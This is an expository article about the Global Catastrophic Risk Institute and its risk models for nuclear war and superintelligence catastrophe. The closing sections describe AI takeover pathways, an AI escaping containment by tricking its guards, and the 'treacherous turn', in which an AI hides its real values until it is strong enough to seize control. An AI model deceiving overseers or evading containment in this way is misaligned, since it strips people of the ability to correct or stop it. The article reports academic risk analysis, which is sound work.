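# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the small independent think-tank model

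## What the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is and what it studies

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small, nonpartisan American think tank that studies events that could badly damage or destroy global civilization. Its subjects include nuclear war, artificial intelligence, pandemics, climate change and asteroid collisions. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011, and Baum still runs it, from New York City. GCRI says its mission is to develop "the best ways to confront humanity's gravest threats", and describes its role as a bridge between scholars and practitioners in government and industry.

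### Founding and present state

Baum and Barrett met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main academic and professional body for people who study risk. Their background in risk analysis shaped much of the institute's later work. Risk analysts estimate how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be, then compare ways of reducing the danger. Baum (2015) observed, while answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, that the analysts who inform decisions most directly usually work on smaller hazards. He and Barrett wanted to apply the same methods to the largest ones.

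Baum studied optics, applied mathematics and electrical engineering before earning a doctorate in geography at Pennsylvania State University, with a dissertation on the economics of climate change. His log, *Updates* (Baum 2026), shows the idea of an institute forming over about three years. He attended a conference on global catastrophic risks at Oxford in July 2008, and that autumn published an opinion piece calling for a combined assessment of such risks. In December 2010 he helped organize sessions on the subject at the Society for Risk Analysis. A year later he announced a new organization for research, education and professional networking.

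Baum said that he and Barrett started a new institute because they knew of no existing one that could work across all the risks with rigorous methods of risk analysis and risk management. Naveena Sadasivam's 2014 profile of Baum in Scientific American, *Evaluating the Risk of Events That Could End Civilization*, likewise traces the founding to a gap he saw in interdisciplinary research. Both accounts rest on the founders' own view of the field. The gap the founders saw was mainly in method, since Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute was already studying many of the same catastrophes, though in a way Baum called more philosophical.

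In late 2026 GCRI is still publishing, on a very small scale. It ended 2024 with what it called its "smallest team ever". Barrett has moved from Director of Research to Senior Advisor because a job with the US government's cybersecurity agency did not allow him to keep the directorship. GCRI is a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs rather than a separate charity. Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs is its fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives donations and handles administration on its behalf. GCRI's output in 2026 includes a collection of articles on world peace, commentaries on AI and on the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and an August report by Baum and four colleagues on how militaries affect catastrophic risk.

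### Global catastrophic risk and existential risk

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events large enough to significantly harm or destroy human civilization at the global scale. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt within a century. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might kill far fewer people and still count as existential, because it would prevent humanity from achieving most of its potential.

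Neither term has a settled definition. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that authors differ over what makes an event an existential catastrophe. Researchers also disagree about the global catastrophe threshold, the severity of harm above which an event counts as a global catastrophe. Some set it at the death of a tenth of the world's population, others at a quarter, and one early proposal put it somewhere between ten thousand and ten million deaths. Others leave death tolls aside and ask whether the event would exceed civilization's resilience and cause its collapse. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 3 to 6% of humanity, so it is far above the lowest of these thresholds but does not qualify under the 10% one. The field's name was also unsettled for a long time. Baum and Tonn's *Introduction* (2015) to a journal issue on catastrophic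 threats listed "global megacrisis", "ultimate harm" and "survival research" among the terms then in use.

GCRI uses the wider term, but with a qualification that its mission statement leaves out. In the 2015 session, Baum acknowledged that readers were often confused on this point and explained that the institute focuses on catastrophes that could cause "major permanent harm", which he called similar to some uses of "existential risk". A disaster from which civilization was certain to recover fully would meet the general definition of a global catastrophe but fall outside the institute's main concern. GCRI's actual subject is therefore closer to existential risk than its name suggests.

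Baum did not argue for the wider label in that session. His other work suggests that it suits him partly because of its audience, though this link to the name is an inference. Arguments about existential risk often appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. Baum accepts the ethics behind these arguments, and told the forum that intrinsic value should count equally wherever and whenever it occurs. But in a 2015 article in the journal *Futures*, he recommended starting from the concerns of the people who make decisions about catastrophes. A diplomat, for example, can want to prevent a nuclear war without having a theory about the far future.

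It is also hard to know beforehand which catastrophes would be permanent. That depends on whether survivors could grow food, keep some institutions working and eventually rebuild, all of which Baum and his colleagues have studied as open questions. The wider term lets them examine a catastrophe without first deciding whether humanity would recover from it.

In this usage, a global catastrophic risk need not involve a high death toll. When asked for an example, Baum named totalitarianism. He also suggested toxic chemicals as a plausible case, but said the harm might not be big enough.

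### Probability and severity

Risk combines the probability that an event will happen with the severity of the harm if it does. In the simplest version the analyst multiplies the two:

expected harm = probability × severity

If an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a given year and would kill four billion people, its expected harm is four million deaths a year. This is the usual reason for taking unlikely catastrophes seriously. But any error in the probability or the death toll carries through to the result. If the true probability is one in ten thousand, the expected harm falls to 400,000 deaths a year, and an analyst may have no good way to tell which figure is right.

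Analysts can count past cases of common hazards such as house fires, but not of a catastrophe that has never happened. Baum (2026) writes that the size of the risk is so hard to determine because the risks are complex and data on past events are lacking. The absence of a catastrophe in the past is weak evidence about its probability. Suppose a type of catastrophe has not occurred in eighty years of records. The chance of this would be about 92% if its probability were 0.1% a year, about 45% at 1%, and almost 9% at 3%. The record is therefore easily compatible with any probability from 0.1% to 1% a year. The calculation also assumes a constant probability, which is a poor assumption for dangers that depend on technology and politics.

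Extinction poses a further problem, because no one would be left to record it. Humans will always find that their species has survived so far, however dangerous its past was. Researchers can partly get around this by using evidence that does not depend on human survival, such as impact craters on the Moon.

Another approach is to study events that stopped short of catastrophe. For a 2018 report on the probability of nuclear war, Baum and his colleagues at GCRI collected 60 historical incidents, including the Cuban missile crisis, and sorted the ways a war could begin into 14 scenarios. The incidents are real data, but how close each came to war is a matter of judgment. Sadasivam, writing in Scientific American about an earlier GCRI study of nuclear war through false alarms, stressed that its margins of error were wide and its predictions deserved little confidence. John Hallam, a disarmament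 campaigner she interviewed, valued the study anyway because it "enables you to think in a disciplined way" about what one would need to know.

Severity can be just as uncertain. Baum regards asteroid collision as the best understood global catastrophic risk, but he concluded in a 2018 paper that its consequences for people remain highly uncertain. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and energy, but not the harvests, trade and government actions that partly determine how many people die in the following years. Climate change raises a similar difficulty. In 2024, Baum used the global catastrophe threshold to examine how uncertainty about extreme harms affects whether climate change counts as a global catastrophic risk.

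Baum avoids ranking the threats. A ranking would be unreliable because their probability and severity are both so uncertain, but he gives different reasons. The risks affect one another, so a nuclear war or pandemic might, for example, interrupt a programme for cooling the climate and cause a second disaster. He also thinks people should rank the actions they can take instead, since a small risk may be cheap to reduce. In 2015 he did suggest that nuclear war and pandemics were probably the largest dangers over the following twelve months, with environmental and technological risks joining them over fifty to a hundred years.

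### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. Superintelligence is AI that significantly exceeds human intelligence; some GCRI papers call it "artificial superintelligence", or ASI. A chess program that beats every human player is not AGI, because it can only play chess. A system that could reason about law, chemistry and cooking as well as an average adult would be AGI without being superintelligent.

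The possibility of recursive self-improvement connects the two ideas. An AGI able to do AI research might design a better version of itself, which could then design a better one still, until the result far surpassed its human makers. Barrett and Baum modeled the ways this process could end in disaster. Their main concern in this area is takeover catastrophe, in which an AI system gains control over the world against human wishes. Researchers can study past false alarms to learn about the risk of nuclear war, but takeover had no comparable history when Baum began writing about it. He has described the early research as speculative and theoretical.

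### From nuclear war to AI to democracy

Baum's interest in AI predates GCRI. With the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel, he surveyed experts at a 2009 conference on AGI about when AI would reach human level. The answers, published in 2011, varied widely. GCRI's first substantial research, however, was on other subjects. In 2013 Barrett, Baum and Kelly Hostetler published a model of inadvertent nuclear war, which starts when one side mistakes a false alarm for a real attack. Other papers from 2013 to 2015 covered adaptation and recovery after a catastrophe, refuges for survivors, and ways to feed people if harvests failed worldwide.

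Baum also presented the nuclear work to diplomats and activists. He spoke at an intergovernmental conference in Vienna in December 2014. He records in *Updates* that he posted a correction two months later because he had given the wrong numbers for his estimate of the probability of inadvertent war.

Early in 2015 Baum and his colleagues changed course. He called their earlier "ad hoc, unfocused mix of projects" the institute's biggest mistake, and said that integrated assessment would now set the priorities. Integrated assessment means studying all global catastrophic risks, and the options for reducing them, in one framework.

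Within a few months, however, a grant for research on superintelligence drew him and Barrett towards AI, and by July 2016 he was writing mostly on that subject. The focus on AI was heaviest from 2017 to 2022. In the publication list in Baum (2025), *Curriculum Vitae*, none of the 15 journal articles dated 2013 to 2016 has AI or superintelligence in its title, but 14 of the 20 dated 2017 to 2022 do. Their subjects range from disagreement among experts about superintelligence to corporate governance and the moral standing of nonhumans in AI ethics. The list covers Baum's papers and not everything GCRI produced, but GCRI's grants for AI projects also date from 2017 to 2022. Work on older interests continued, with two reports modelling nuclear war in 2018 and a paper on nuclear explosives against asteroids in 2019.

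In January 2023 Baum announced a shift towards what he called public scholarship, meaning contributions to public and policy debate. His work changed more markedly in April 2025, when he began a series of articles on how catastrophic risk and threats to American democracy are connected. He believed that the 2024 US election and the Trump administration had increased both. By July 2026 he had published seven articles in the series, on subjects such as political corruption, government procedure and citizen organizing. In 2024 he also published an assessment of whether large language models, the kind of AI behind current chatbots, could take over the world, and he has continued to write commentaries on AI risk since.

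GCRI's research provides evidence through risk models, comparative assessments, surveys of AGI projects, historical comparisons and conceptual arguments. How much influence such a small institute can have is a separate question, and the relevant evidence includes its grants, staff lists, publications and traces of its work in policy debates.

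## Estimating the risk of nuclear war from incidents and fault trees

Nuclear weapons have been used in one war, in 1945, when the United States had the only bombs and could use them without fear of retaliation. The rate implied by one nuclear war in 72 years, about 1.4% a year, is therefore a poor guide to the risk today. GCRI's researchers instead study the steps that would lead to a nuclear war. Some of those steps, such as false alarms, have happened often enough to count.

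### How a fault tree works

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, called the top event, and works down to the conditions that would produce it. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often it will lose all power, which happens if the mains fail AND the backup generator does not start. The generator does not start if it has no fuel OR its battery is flat. If the mains fail once every two years, the fuel is missing 2% of the time and the battery is flat 3% of the time, the generator will fail just under 5% of the time, and the hospital should expect a blackout about once in forty years. Analysts multiply at an AND gate and, when the probabilities are small, roughly add at an OR gate.

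The probabilities under an AND gate must be conditional, so the generator's figure must be how often it fails when the mains are already down. If the storms that bring down power lines also flood the fuel tank, an estimate of 2% is much too low. Nuclear war raises the same problem, because a crisis can make alarms more frequent and leaders more willing to believe them.

### False alarms between the United States and Russia

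Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, applied the method to inadvertent war, the kind set off by a false alarm. Their calculation has this form:

rate of war = sum over all types of false alarm of (rate of that type × probability that every later safeguard fails)

The tree follows the procedure of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missiles. When either satellites or radar pick up a possible launch, officers hold a Missile Display Conference. If the other type of sensor appears to confirm it, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If NORAD then has high confidence in the warning, a Missile Attack Conference brings in the president, who has to decide whether to launch before the incoming missiles could disrupt a response. Russia's procedure is assumed to be roughly equivalent.

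The paper's alarm data come from American records for 1977 to 1983. Officers held between 43 and 255 display conferences a year. They held two threat assessment conferences in each of three years and none in the other four. The paper identifies no Missile Attack Conference in the United States. The nearest equivalent happened in Russia in 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket looked to radar operators like a submarine-launched missile and President Boris Yeltsin had to consider a nuclear response.

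The data therefore run out just where the decision to launch begins. For safeguards that had never failed, the authors started by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the *n* occasions when the safeguard had held:

f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

The average of this distribution is 1/(n + 2). The *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to the paper sets *n* to 1 for a launch decision in calm times, because only the 1995 case seemed relevant. This gives an average probability of one in three that a leader who receives a convincing false warning will launch, which is high for an estimate based on a single case in which the leader did not launch. With no cases from a crisis, the supplement keeps the flat distribution for crisis decisions, with an average of one half.

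The model uses a yearly probability of a US–Russian crisis between 0 and 6%, with 2% most likely, which corresponds to one Cuban missile crisis in fifty years. It uses an assumed crisis length of 13 to 30 days. At 2% a year and three weeks per crisis, the two countries spend an average of about ten hours a year in crisis.

Those few hours matter because the standard of evidence drops. The security analyst Bruce Blair, quoted in the paper, wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that any two of the three justified high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence already points towards an attack, so one faulty sensor may be enough. The paper therefore counts a single-sensor alarm during a crisis as serious if officers could not explain it in time.

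Whether officers can resolve an alarm before the deadline for a decision depends on the type of missile. If *w* is the time available for a decision and *y* is the average time officers need to resolve an alarm, the probability that it is still unresolved at the deadline is exp(−w/y). The most likely value of *y* is 3.5 minutes. In a crisis, Russian leaders have about 16 minutes to respond to an apparent attack by land-based missiles, so around 1% of these alarms would remain unresolved. They have practically no time to respond to an apparent attack from a submarine close to the coast, so nearly all of those alarms would remain unresolved.

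Barrett and colleagues also included nuclear terrorism, since one country might mistake a terrorist bomb for an attack by the other, but it contributed very little. With calm periods included, the median rate of alarms serious enough to reach a leader was 0.01 a year from ordinary causes and 0.0006 a year from terrorism.

The calculation was run 10,000 times, with new random values for the uncertain inputs each time, under two assumptions about when war could start. Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time in the "Danger Calm" case, but only during a crisis in the "Safe Calm" case.

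| Annual probability of inadvertent war | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of runs produced very high probabilities. Comparing the two means suggests that about half the risk in the Danger Calm case comes from quiet periods, which much of the literature on crisis stability leaves out. This holds only if leaders would consider launching in peacetime, and the main support for that is the one-in-three average.

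### From one year to fifty

Annual figures of this size are hard to judge until one extends them over a longer period. If wars occur at random at a constant rate of λ a year, the probability of at least one within T years is

1 − exp(−λT)

At 1% a year for 50 years, λT is 0.5 and the probability of at least one war is about 39%. Multiplying 1% by 50 gives 50%, which is too high because 0.5 is the average number of wars, and some fifty-year periods would have more than one. If the rate varies in a known way, its average over the period replaces λ.

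Under the Danger Calm assumptions, the median estimate of the probability that a false alarm starts a nuclear war within 50 years is about 36%, with an interval from 1% to 97%. Even someone who accepts the whole model can't tell from this interval whether such a war is very unlikely or almost certain.

The model is more useful for comparing policies. Under Safe Calm, the estimated risk is roughly proportional to the probability of a crisis, so an error in that probability changes the total but hardly affects the ratio between the risks under different policies. Barrett and colleagues tested a proposal to keep missile submarines far from the other country's coast, which would give leaders more time. The median in the Danger Calm case fell from 0.9% to 0.5% if one country moved its submarines credibly, and to 0.3% if both did. They warned that one country might exploit the other's trust in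 the arrangement to launch a surprise attack.

They also tested lowering alert levels half the time, at moments the other side could not detect. When both countries did this, the risk fell by about half. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that a country on lowered alert would never launch in response to a false alarm. The submarine result depends on more of the model, including how quickly officers resolve alarms.

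Barrett (2016) returned to the subject in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), he recommended, among other things, that the United States consider changing its forces in visible ways that would make them less of a threat to Russia's ability to retaliate.

### Fourteen routes to war

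False alarms are only one way for a nuclear war to begin, and the United States and Russia are only two of the countries that could start one. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War*, a GCRI working paper, tried to cover every important route between any nuclear-armed states. They divided these into two branches:

λ(war) = λ(threat) × P(threat) + λ(false) × P(false)

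The first term is the rate of events that could provoke a deliberate first strike, multiplied by the probability that such an event leads to one. The second is the rate at which a state wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack, multiplied by the probability that it launches a nuclear strike in response.

The first branch has six scenarios. A state may be fighting a conventional war, supporting one side in a proxy war, or facing a crisis without war, and each situation can escalate intentionally or inadvertently. The second branch has eight scenarios, four of which begin with a nuclear explosion that is not an act of war: an unauthorized detonation, a terrorist group's home-made weapon, or an accident on home or foreign soil. The other four begin with a false alarm caused by a military exercise, a nonmilitary event such as a rocket launch, human error, or a technical fault.

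The paper lists 60 incidents, from the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to the mistaken missile alert in Hawaii in January 2018. Baum and colleagues thought this might be the largest collection of its kind. In one incident, during the Cuban missile crisis, a bear set off an intruder alarm at a base in Minnesota, and a base in Wisconsin sounded the launch alarm by mistake. Nuclear bombers headed for the runway.

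The paper gives no overall probability. A total would need a rate and a chance of escalation for each scenario, and according to the paper, filling these in would take considerable guesswork and probably produce a badly mistaken answer. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler were less cautious in 2013, when they filled similar gaps with wide distributions and published the result. Part of the difference is scope. The earlier model took its steps from a known American procedure, but no comparable procedure connects a proxy war in Asia to a nuclear strike.

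Baum and colleagues note that 11 of the 14 scenarios involve some kind of mistake, which they say raises questions about how reliable nuclear deterrence is. They add that a real answer would need probabilities. This matters because the count of 11 depends on how finely they divided each branch, and they split false alarms into four. If incidents are counted instead, 29 of the 60 fall under the three scenarios of intentional escalation, but neither count shows which route is most likely.

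### Modeling the damage

*A Model for the Impacts of Nuclear War* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) divides the severity of a nuclear war into five branches, one for each main effect of a detonation. Thermal radiation burns people and starts fires. Blast destroys buildings. Ionizing radiation sickens and kills people, both immediately and through fallout. An electromagnetic pulse can disable electrical equipment over a wide area. The fifth branch, human perceptions, covers how people and governments react. The effects depend on how many weapons explode, how powerful they are and where they fall.

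The model's branches affect one another. For example, an electromagnetic pulse that knocks out electricity also hampers hospitals treating burns. The model also includes links to pandemics and global warming. Baum and Barrett present it as a way to calculate the total impact, but their abstract gives no total. A total would have to include political reactions and the world's food supply after the war, both of which are very uncertain.

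The clearest case is nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. On how severe it would be for people, Baum (2015) wrote in *The Risk of Nuclear Winter* that "the short answer is nobody knows". Scientists also disagree about the physics. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, detailed simulations of a regional war put most of the soot too low in the atmosphere to stay there long, and none produced a nuclear winter. Earlier studies had found much larger effects. The result does not settle what a full US–Russian exchange would do. Baum has used the danger of nuclear winter to argue for "winter-safe deterrence", a proposal to rely less on large nuclear arsenals.

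### What a near miss is evidence of

Anyone who estimates the probability of nuclear war has to decide how to interpret incidents that did not lead to one. A false alarm that reaches a general may show that the system is dangerous, or that its safeguards work. Baum and colleagues cite both views. Lewis and colleagues argued in a 2014 report for the British think tank Chatham House that many incidents came quite close to nuclear use. Tertrais argued in 2017 that no incident since the Second World War had come that close.

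In the 2013 model, a near miss raises the estimated rate of alarms but lowers the estimated chance that an alarm reaches a leader, because the safeguards stopped it. Suppose that 37 years of records contain *n* serious alarms, none of which reached a leader. The alarm rate is n/37 a year, and the model's formula gives an average probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next one gets through. Multiplying the two gives 2.3% a year for 10 alarms and 2.5% for 30, so tripling the number of alarms barely changes the result. Barrett and colleagues found a weaker form of this effect in the full model, where cutting the assumed number of alarms reduced the risk less than proportionally. Under this method, the length of the peaceful record can affect the estimate more than the number of near misses in it.

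The simple calculation ignores clear differences between near misses. In 1979 a technician loaded a training tape into a live NORAD computer, which then displayed a major Soviet attack. Radar and satellites provided an independent check, as designed. They showed nothing, and officers ended their conference about the threat after six minutes. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two nuclear bombs, and five of the six safety devices on one of them failed. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning to be false and did not report it. He was right, but it is hard to say how many other officers would have done the same.

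The basic facts of some incidents are disputed. By one account, the captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba in 1962 wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, stopped him. The submarine's communications officer later recalled that Arkhipov had calmed the captain down but that the crew never came close to launching deliberately. Baum and colleagues report both versions without choosing between them.

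They propose a research plan to address the wider dispute. They picture each state as having an inclination to use nuclear weapons, which rises in a crisis, and a threshold that this inclination must cross before the state uses them. Researchers would judge how near each incident came to the threshold, what kept it from crossing and whether the same thing would prevent the next one from doing so. These are better questions than whether near misses are alarming in general, but answering them still requires historical judgements on which experts disagree.

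### The record and the authors' judgement

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their list of incidents is incomplete. They expected that they had found a large share of the conventional wars and of the incidents involving the United States, whose records are relatively open, but few of the incidents related to nuclear terrorism. They found no incidents for two scenarios, inadvertent escalation in a proxy war and an accidental detonation on foreign soil. The alarm data are also incomplete. NORAD stopped releasing its figures in the mid-1980s, so the 2013 paper used seven years of American data to represent both countries for almost four decades.

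Missing cases could raise or lower an estimate. Unknown false alarms would mean that triggers are more common than they appear, but also that safeguards have held more often. Unknown incidents in which several safeguards failed would change the estimate most, and governments have good reason to keep those secret.

The estimates also depend heavily on judgement. Barrett and colleagues found that the inputs contributing most to the uncertainty included the time available for decisions, the number of threat assessments, the probability that leaders would launch, and whether an alarm would indicate land-based or submarine missiles. For the last, they allowed any value from 0 to 1. They described some of the terrorism inputs as "somewhat arbitrary". They also thought that their estimates of crises and terrorism were probably too high, and that omitting some routes to war made the total too low.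 They advised giving more weight to ranges and overall trends than to particular values.

They tested the results against history, but the test is weak. The 37 years without an inadvertent war rule out only annual probabilities above about 8%, at the 95% confidence level. Both of their means are well below that, but an estimate a thousand times smaller would also pass.

Spencer Graves, who has proposed a similar method based on past incidents, defends the use of subjective probabilities. He argues that refusing to speculate has the same practical effect as treating the probability as negligible, which is itself an unrealistic speculation. This is a fair reply to anyone who ignores the danger because they have no number for it. It is a weaker argument for any particular number, since one can take a risk seriously with only a wide range of probabilities.

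### Other estimates

*Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (Baum 2018) reviews the small literature that estimates the risk of nuclear war. Several estimates are near 1% a year. The engineer Martin Hellman suggested in 2008 that deterrence between the United States and Russia fails at about that rate from all causes. For a war that starts with a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis, he calculated a risk of 0.02% to 0.5% a year. He multiplied a 6% annual rate of triggering events by a one-in-three chance of a full crisis, then by two probabilities of escalation, each of which he could only place between 10% and 50%.

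Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, retrospectively put the expected probability of nuclear war over a 66-year period above 50%. By the formula above, this equals a constant rate of just over 1% a year. Baum objects that Lundgren gave no ranges for his inputs, many of which were personal estimates. Lundgren's 21.3% probability of nuclear war for the Cuban missile crisis is based on what President Kennedy and his national security adviser thought the odds had been.

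The agreement around 1% is weaker than it looks, because Barrett and colleagues took their most likely crisis rate from Hellman, and his 1% covered all causes of war while theirs covered only false alarms. Estimates built on other assumptions differ widely. Marsh's 1985 study, the source of the same American alarm data, calculated that radar and satellite would independently give false alarms of land-based missiles at the same time about once in 20,000 years. The Danger Calm median is more than a hundred times higher, largely because Barrett and colleagues did not require two sensors to fail together by chance. At the other extreme, the mathematician Bernard Bereanu concluded in the early 1980s that accidental war was certain to happen eventually. Baum points out that Bereanu assumed that missile flight times would keep shrinking and that leaders would always launch if they could not resolve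 an alarm, although Petrov and Yeltsin did not.

Baum concluded that policymakers' failure to use the analysis had replaced the analysis itself as the main obstacle, and he urged researchers to put more effort into reaching policymakers. His conclusion is doubtful for the total probability because the intervals are so wide. An official told that the fifty-year risk is between 1% and 97% has little to act on. His case is stronger for comparisons between policies, such as where to keep submarines.

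A long-run average also helps little during a particular war. Baum's description of his February 2026 commentary on Ukraine says that the risk of nuclear escalation may seem low but that there are warning signs of possible change. The 2018 model can help organize such signs but not quantify them. The fighting in Ukraine that began in the 2010s could count in the model as a direct war or as a crisis between NATO and Russia, depending on one's perspective. Baum describes his March 2026 commentary on the Iran war as a lesson in "tragically bad high-stakes decision-making", with implications for nuclear proliferation. Proliferation would add new states and rivalries to the calculation, and Baum and colleagues had left its future course for later research.

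## Theoretical models of a superintelligence catastrophe

GCRI's researchers could collect 60 incidents that bear on nuclear war, but a superintelligence catastrophe has no precedent, so a model of one has to take its steps from theory. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents such a model, a fault tree called ASI-PATH. It draws mainly on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and on a 2015 survey of proposed safeguards by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy.

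### From a seed AI to catastrophe

In the model's scenario, people build a seed AI, which can improve its own hardware or software. The AI improves itself recursively until it becomes superintelligent, a process called "takeoff." It then gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely, and uses that advantage to cause a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction.

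The top of the tree breaks this story into six conditions joined by AND, so a catastrophe of this kind happens only if all of them hold:

1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the superintelligence from acting unsafely.

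The first three conditions give an AI control of the world, and the other three lead it to use that control to cause a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assumed, without endorsing the view, that losing control is not a catastrophe in itself. Their model therefore would not count it as a catastrophe if a superintelligence took over against everyone's wishes and then treated people well.

Several designs could meet the second condition. An AGI at human level could serve as a seed AI, since humans can already program AIs. So could a "self-improvement specialist", which is worse than people at most things but unusually good at coding and AI research. A third design would partly copy the human brain, and whole brain emulation would copy all of it. Emulation has its own AND gate because engineers would have to scan a brain, translate the scan into digital form and run the result.

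Containment means any measure that stops an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, whether by limiting the takeoff or by restraining the resulting superintelligence. A "hard" takeoff is too fast for people to intervene, while a "soft" one leaves them time. Either kind could come from more or faster hardware, or from better software. Developers might not try to contain the superintelligence, or might even want it to take over. If they do try to contain it, it might escape by tricking its guards. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if either barrier fails, but then explain that the AI must both take off and escape restraint. The second reading fits their definition, since one working barrier would be enough to stop the AI.

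They were least confident about goals. Some researchers want a mathematical proof, before launch, that an AI's goals will stay safe as it improves itself. Others would steer its goals during takeoff through reward and punishment, somewhat as parents raise a child. This second approach requires a soft takeoff. Either approach can fail because nobody tries it, because the theory is wrong, because of a coding error or because an adversary interferes. In a classic example of mistaken theory, designers tell an AI only to play chess well, and it seizes the world's resources to play better.

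### Where people could break the path

Barrett and Baum attached five kinds of intervention to the tree. Review boards could stop or defund dangerous projects, much as the US health department reviews risky biomedical research, though they might miss secret projects and those in other countries. Support for safety research could make unsafe goals less likely, and it acts at 30 points in the tree, one for each combination of approach, type of failure and stage. Enhancing human abilities, for example with brain–computer interfaces, might let people keep up with a soft takeoff, but by definition not with a hard one. Confinement builds restrictions into the AI, such as allowing it only to answer questions. Under AI enforcement, one AI stops others from gaining a decisive advantage, if someone has designed it to.

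How much these measures would help depends on how the branches combine, and nobody knows how they combine for goal safety. Safe goals might require both measures built in before launch and further measures during takeoff, or one set might be enough. Barrett and Baum therefore labelled two gates "AND/OR?".

An example with invented probabilities shows how much this matters. Suppose there is an 80% chance that superintelligence is possible, a 50% chance that someone then creates a seed AI, a 50% chance that containment fails, a 90% chance that the AI does not correct its own goals, and no chance of deterring it. These multiply to 18%. Suppose also that the measures before launch and the measures during takeoff each fail 40% of the time, independently. If either set is enough to make the AI's goals safe, the goals are unsafe only when both fail, which happens 16% of the time, and the probability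 of catastrophe is 2.9%. If both sets are necessary, the goals are unsafe when at least one fails, which happens 64% of the time, and the probability of catastrophe is 11.5%, four times as high.

Barrett and Baum published no probabilities of their own. They offered the tree as a way to communicate, find the main uncertainties, choose which early events to monitor and prepare for later quantitative estimates. The uncertain gates led them to prioritize research on what combination of measures would make an AI's goals safe. They did not claim that their list of interventions was complete or that superintelligence would ever arrive, and they expected to revise the model. Their boldest claim was that pathways to this catastrophe are "not fundamentally different" from pathways to other technological disasters, so established risk analysis can handle them.

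### Bostrom and Goertzel on the same tree

A year later, *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) gave the first numbers and used the tree to compare the views of Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had criticized Bostrom's book. It found that the two disagreed about the third, fourth and fifth conditions.

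Containment is easier if people can recognize bad values in an AI while it is still weak. Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI realizes that people would shut it down if they knew its real values, and so behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel thinks such an AI would give itself away, because lies are hard to keep consistent and the AI would probably misbehave before it learned what people object to or how to hide it. Baum and colleagues named this view the "sordid stumble".

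Bostrom argues that human values are complicated, and that an AI whose only goal is to count grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human values. Goertzel, following Sotala, replies that AIs are getting better at learning complicated things, so human values may be only somewhat harder to learn than other concepts. Baum and colleagues add that almost every human has broadly acceptable values but almost none could take over the world, which suggests that an AI may also acquire good values more easily than the ability to take over the world. They acknowledge that AI cognition might differ too much from human cognition for the comparison to hold.

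An AI with bad goals might also change them. Bostrom expects the AI to protect its goals, because a future self with different goals would not pursue the current ones. Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds may converge on universal values such as joy, growth and choice, although he concedes that these values might permit things people would find abhorrent.

Baum and colleagues derived the probabilities from the two men's arguments, then weighted the arguments by their own judgment of how plausible each was. Neither expert supplied probabilities himself.

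| Condition | Probability on Bostrom's view | Probability on Goertzel's view | Weight given to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| People fail to make the goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Goertzel receives the rest of each weight, so the weighted probability that containment fails is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.51. The same step gives 0.55 for the second row of the table and 0.905 for the third. With the other three conditions set to certainty for convenience, the probability of catastrophe is:

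P = 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905 ≈ 0.25

Bostrom's arguments alone give a probability of 0.51, and Goertzel's give 0.10. Most of this fivefold gap comes from disagreement about the AI's goals. The fourth condition is 2.25 times as likely on Bostrom's view, while containment failure is only 1.2 times as likely, because Baum and colleagues thought that judging an AI's values was just one part of containing it. Weighting the two views equally gives 0.26, almost the same result as Baum and colleagues' own weights. The match is a coincidence, since they gave Goertzel more weight on two conditions and Bostrom more on the third, and the effects nearly cancel.

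Baum and colleagues said they had chosen the numbers with little effort, mainly for illustration. They thought 0.25 was probably too high, since a seed AI is far from certain, and that views held by neither Bostrom nor Goertzel could move the result almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Even so, they wrote that the two men would seem to agree that the risk is major, because a 10% chance of catastrophe could justify extensive regulation. This does not follow, because the 10% depends on inputs that Goertzel did not choose and on treating three uncertain conditions as certain.

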